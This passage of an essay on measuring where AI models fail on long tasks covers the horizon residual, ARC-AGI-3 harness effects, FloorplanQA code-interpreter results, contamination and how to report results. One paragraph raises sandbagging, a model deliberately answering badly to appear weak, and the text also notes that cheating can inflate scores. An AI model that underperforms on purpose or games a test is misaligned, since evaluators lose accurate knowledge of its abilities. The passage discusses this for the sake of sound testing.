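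*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the last observation. The tester first measures how often a model completes each stage of a long task from a clean starting point, then multiplies those rates to predict how often it will complete the whole task. If a coding agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time, it should complete all four 41% of the time (0.8<sup>4</sup>). An actual success rate near 41% would need no further explanation. If the rate is only 10%, something about the longer task adds difficulty beyond that of the separate repairs.

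They call the natural logarithm of predicted over actual success the *horizon residual*. In this example it is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. A residual of zero means that success on the short stages fully predicts success on the long task. A negative residual means that the model did better than predicted, perhaps by catching its own mistakes.

Peng and colleagues cite a test called ChainSWE, in which AI agents fixed a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, almost half (318) were on bugs that the same agents fixed when they started from correct code, so those failures can't be explained by the bugs being too hard.

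The residual doesn't identify the cause. Starting each stage fresh removes old errors, shortens the text and often shows the model where each part of the job begins and ends. To separate these effects, a tester has to change one thing at a time, for instance by repairing the code but keeping the conversation. Comparing runs isn't enough. In another software benchmark that Peng and colleagues discuss, none of the 71 runs in which the agent compressed its history midway succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compression may have caused the failures, or the agents may have used it in runs that were already going badly.

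### The limit is real either way

Someone who needs the whole task done can't rely on an agent that solves 2% of twelve-disk puzzles, whether it lacks the method or makes one mistake in a thousand moves. Peng and colleagues accept this and treat tests of complete tasks as legitimate in their own right. Such tests measure what an agent will do in use, which predictions based on short stages can get badly wrong.

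These failures can also arguably be called failures of reasoning. Utsho and colleagues define reasoning as a series of valid steps from the start to the goal. By that definition, a model that makes an illegal move at step 40 has failed to reason, whatever the cause. This definition is reasonable, but because it ignores the cause, the collapse can't then be evidence that the model was only matching patterns.

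The cause of the fall matters mainly because it determines which remedies will work. Votes and automatic checks catch independent slips, and a clean restart helps when old errors are in the way. These remedies will do little for a model that makes the same mistake every time or has no method. The cause also affects how long the limit is likely to last. If a new model slips a tenth as often, its 50% point moves from between nine and ten disks to between twelve and thirteen, even if its method is no better.

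## How far does a measured failure point hold for other settings, tasks and later models?

Testers measure a failure point with one model, in one test setup, on one set of tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, shows how much the setup alone can matter. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. A model's score depends on how far it gets and how few actions it needs compared with people.

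ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. On an early leaderboard reposted on the forum Elektrine, the best of the four frontier models scored 0.3%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in one setup and 70.3% in another.

### One model, two setups

ARC Prize runs models in two harnesses, its term for the software around a model. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations, a step known as compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two at six settings of reasoning effort:

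| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, raising effort from low to maximum adds 45 points. With the adapter, all six scores are within about three points of each other. The model mostly needs to keep the reasoning it has already done, but a tester who had only the standard harness would conclude that it needs a lot of reasoning to play these games. The adapter's best run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best standard run, so higher spending doesn't explain the adapter's higher score.

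A change of harness can also move the failure point within a single game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a six-level game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. With retained reasoning and compaction, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six, which moved its failure point from level 2 or earlier to beyond the last level. OpenAI chose this game as an illustration, so the effect is probably smaller in most others.

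GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% reflects both the model and the software around it, although The Next Web headlined its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness and, as The Decoder reports, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. GPT-6 Astra is far ahead in both kinds of setup. The comparison is rough because OpenAI ran the 38.3% test in its own software. OpenAI also calls the gain a tripling, but 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

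Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one score per release without naming the harness. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, a rise of 92 points, but the rise in the standard harness was 55 points.

The harness can even change which model ranks first. The next table combines the standard scores that Faisal reports with the scores on ARC Prize's results page.

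| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Gemini 4 Argon is 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 in one column and level with it in the other. Faisal confirms the adapter figures for the two lower rows. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 presumably comes from an adapter too, since it is so far above the model's standard score.

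ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things, which seems right. The standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, and part of what it tests is how well each model decides what to write down. The adapter is closer to what a customer gets from a developer's own product. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

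### What a code interpreter fixes

Tools move some failure points a long way but don't change others. *FloorplanQA* (Rodionov, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) gave models furnished rooms as text. Each room is a list of coordinates in metres for the walls, doors and furniture, and comes with eight questions. Of the 2,000 rooms, 200 come from interiors that people designed and 1,800 from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

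The researchers ran GPT-4.1 twice on the 200 human-designed rooms, once with text alone and once with a Python interpreter, which let it write and run code.

| Task | What the model has to find | Text only | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair distance | Distance between the centres of two objects | 56% | 99% |
| View angle | Angle between north and a line from one object to another | 55% | 96% |
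| Visibility | Objects that block the line between two others | 46.5% | 86.5% |
| Repositioning | How far an object can slide before it touches something | 47% | 83.5% |
| Placement | Whether a new piece of furniture fits | 64.5% | 95% |
| Free space | Total unoccupied floor area | 16% | 44% |
| Max box | Area of the largest empty rectangle | 7.5% | 3% |
| Shortest path | Shortest route that keeps clear of the furniture | 25% | 12.5% |

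Measuring a distance takes a known formula and a lot of arithmetic, because the centre of an irregular sofa depends on all its corners. Python does this arithmetic without errors. Finding the largest empty rectangle requires a search through positions and angles, which the model must design itself. In one room, GPT-4.1's program returned a rectangle of 5.57 square metres when one of 7.57 would fit. In a repositioning question, its code counted furniture touching something as a collision and calculated that a dishwasher with 1.96 metres of free space couldn't move.

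The drop on the largest rectangle is small in absolute terms, from 15 correct answers to 6. On 200 of the generated rooms, correct answers fell only from 24 to 23, so we can safely conclude only that the interpreter didn't help. On shortest paths it clearly hurt performance. It halved the score in the human-designed rooms and lowered it from 51% to 34% in the generated ones.

The effect of Python also depends on the room. With it, GPT-4.1 got better at the free-space and repositioning tasks in the human-designed rooms but worse at both in the generated ones, where its free-space score fell from 41% to 28.5%. The collision mistake may explain the drop in repositioning, since the generated rooms have large appliances standing exactly against a wall. Rodionov and colleagues don't test this explanation.

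They conclude that reasoning about algorithms is the bottleneck on the hardest tasks and that numerical precision matters much less, which fits the faulty programs they reproduce. But they tested only one model from April 2025 and a smaller version of it, and both had to write their own code. A model that writes better code, or one connected to a ready-made search program, might do much better, and the researchers recommend connecting models to such programs. Similarly, in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi, a model that fails to write out the moves can still write a program that lists them.

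### Why the real limit may be higher

A failure point shows what a model managed under certain conditions, so it is usually a lower bound on what the model could manage under better ones.

Token limits are the clearest example of a setting that can change a model's score. In the main test of *FloorplanQA*, Gemini 2.5 Flash hit its limit on 50.6% of the questions and scored 39.2% overall, the second-lowest result of fifteen models. On the questions it finished, it was right 79% of the time, slightly more often than the overall leader, GPT-OSS 120B, at 77%. The 79% overstates its accuracy on the full test, because models mostly ran out of tokens on the hardest questions. With no limit, its overall score could have been anywhere from 39%, if every unfinished answer had been wrong, to 90%, if every one had been right.

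Better software around the model can also raise the limit. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card for nine hours, without internet access. The agents tried out a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The best entry reached 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. One of the entries also used further training, and Frieder credits the results to many choices together. There is no score for the same model in a plain setup, so we can't tell how much the additions helped. Still, testing one prompt in one harness is far from enough to find a model's limit.

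A model may also score below its ability. It may stop partway through a long answer, like the models that cut short their lists of Tower of Hanoi moves. It could also deliberately answer badly, which researchers call sandbagging, if its training has rewarded it for appearing weak. A success curve doesn't distinguish these failures from a real inability to solve the task. Testers can read the failed answers for signs of giving up, vary the prompt, or briefly train the model on a few correct solutions. If the score then rises sharply, the model could probably do most of the task already.

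Lucky guesses, a lenient judge or cheating can put the measured failure point too high, so not every score is a lower bound. Results also become weaker evidence of the model's own ability as the surrounding software does more of the work. In a third harness, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code, and for one maze game it built separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize regards those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

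### Practice on similar items

Training can also raise a model's failure point without making the model better at anything else. If the training data included the test items or close variants of them, the model will get further on the test than on unfamiliar problems of the same difficulty.

Keeping the items secret prevents only part of this. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the two earlier benchmarks in the series, models receive coloured grids as numbers. In its analysis of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize pointed to models that named the right colours for those numbers when nothing in the prompt mentioned colours. The models had evidently learned from ARC puzzles, so the format was no longer new to them, even if they hadn't seen the secret puzzles.

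A benchmark with a generator can replace its items whenever needed. If a model scores 85% on the published items and 60% on new ones from the same generator, it has probably memorised some answers. A score of 85% on both rules out memorised answers as the explanation, but the model may still have learned patterns in how the generator makes items. Kumar acknowledges this limit for ShapeCodeBench, the test of copying pictures of circles and squares. Its Easy pictures always contain one to three shapes, with a radius or width between 64 and 160 pixels, and the edge of the picture never cuts a shape off. A model trained on thousands of such pictures would have learned these patterns before being tested on new ones.

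A model could also be trained on the test pictures by accident. Each picture depends only on its level and a starting number, called a seed. The generator is public, and the published test uses seeds 0 to 49 at every level, so a developer who made training pictures with seeds from zero upwards would recreate the test exactly, perhaps without noticing. Kumar suggests using the generator for training in future, which would make this more likely.

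To find out whether a model has learned only the generator, a tester has to change the generator, for example by adding triangles or larger shapes. If the model's score drops, the new pictures may simply be harder, so the tester also needs a second model that never trained on the old pictures. If the second model's score hardly changes while the first model's falls steeply, the first model's skill was narrow.

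A higher score after further training may therefore mean that the training brought out an ability a plain prompt missed, or that it taught the model that particular test. The difference doesn't matter to a company whose work consists of exactly the kind of problem on the test. Others can check whether the gain also appears on problems from another source.

### From the benchmark to other work

In *FloorplanQA*, whether GPT-4.1's results on generated rooms carried over to more realistic, human-designed ones depended on whether it could use Python. With text alone, it found 95.5% of the distances in the generated rooms and 56% in the human-designed ones. With Python, the scores were 99.5% and 99%. The generated furniture consists entirely of rectangles parallel to the axes, while the human-designed rooms have irregular outlines at all angles and about 152 corners per room, compared with 41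 to 47 in the generated rooms.

When Rodionov and colleagues rewrote some rooms in XML, another text format, accuracy changed by at most about three points. When they kept the geometry the same but swapped the objects' names, so that the object called "sofa" had the outline of a chair, GPT-OSS 120B's score on repositioning fell from 60.5% to 40%. They suspect that the model sometimes looked for something shaped like a sofa instead of using the coordinates it had.

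Results may not carry over even between benchmarks in the same series. In ARC Prize's table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses may account for some of the gap on ARC-AGI-3, but much of it could reflect a real difference in ability, because the first two benchmarks consist of fixed puzzles and the third requires exploration.

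Applying a measured failure point to paid work is an even bigger step, because such work often has no single right answer. ARC Prize accepts that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and lack the open-endedness of the real world. This difference probably matters, since models in METR's newer tests did worse on work that needed judgement.

A failure point also goes out of date quickly, though not for all models at once. The best verified commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 scored 37.6% in December 2025, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, the strongest models went from almost zero to full marks in eight months, but many others still mostly failed, including Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026 that scored only 2.8%.

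### Mistakes on easy items

A model may still make mistakes on tasks far below its failure point. The evidence comes from a study in *Nature* by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), which has the same lead author as the later work on the 18 ability scales. The researchers tested several families of language models on tasks such as addition and anagrams, whose difficulty for people they could estimate. The models did better on easier items, but the researchers found no level of difficulty, however low, at which the models made no mistakes.

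Those models are now old, but *FloorplanQA* provides an unplanned test of the claim on newer ones. GPT-5 mini, a 2025 model, correctly found the distance between two objects in all 600 generated kitchens. With 95% confidence, this puts its true failure rate below about 0.5% (0.995<sup>600</sup> is about 0.05), though no number of successes could show that the rate is zero. It made two errors in 600 generated living rooms and two in 600 generated bedrooms. So the model came close to an error-free region on one narrow, simple kind of item.

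The region was small. On human-designed rooms, the same model got only 32.5% of the distances right, although the token limit may have cut off some of the answers counted as failures. METR's results show a similar limit on broader work, where Claude Opus 4.6 still failed some software tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. The 2024 claim therefore looks too strong for narrow tasks with a uniform format, but it still seems sound as a warning about mixed work, where an item that looks easy to a person may contain something the model handles badly.

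Small failure rates matter more on easy items because people tend not to check the answers. A model that fails 0.3% of the time makes about 30 mistakes in 10,000 requests.

### What to report with a failure point

François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, accepts that companies test with different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder. For a failure point, a complete report has six parts:

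- **Model and date:** the exact version, and when the test took place.
- **Setup:** the prompt, the tools, the token limit, the reasoning effort, what the model keeps between requests, and the cost.
- **Scale:** what increases from one level to the next, and whether people, a formula or other models' results set the levels.
- **Success rate demanded:** the threshold, preferably with a second one.
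- **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval, the number of separate items and runs, and how the tester counted unfinished answers and cheating.
- **Range of tasks tried:** the easiest and hardest levels, the kinds of item, and whether the model could have seen them before.

All of this fits in a short paragraph. Here is an invented example for the Tower of Hanoi:

> On a fitted logistic curve, the success rate of Model A (version of 3 November 2026, tested on 20 November) falls below 80% at 6.4 disks (95% interval 6.1 to 6.7) and below 50% at 7.3 disks (7.0 to 7.6). The model attempted 40 new random starting positions, once each, at every size from 3 to 10 disks. It ran at high reasoning effort without tools and had to write out every move in a single reply of up to 64,000 tokens. Replies that reached the limit (4%) count as failures. The test cost $310 and included only this kind of puzzle.
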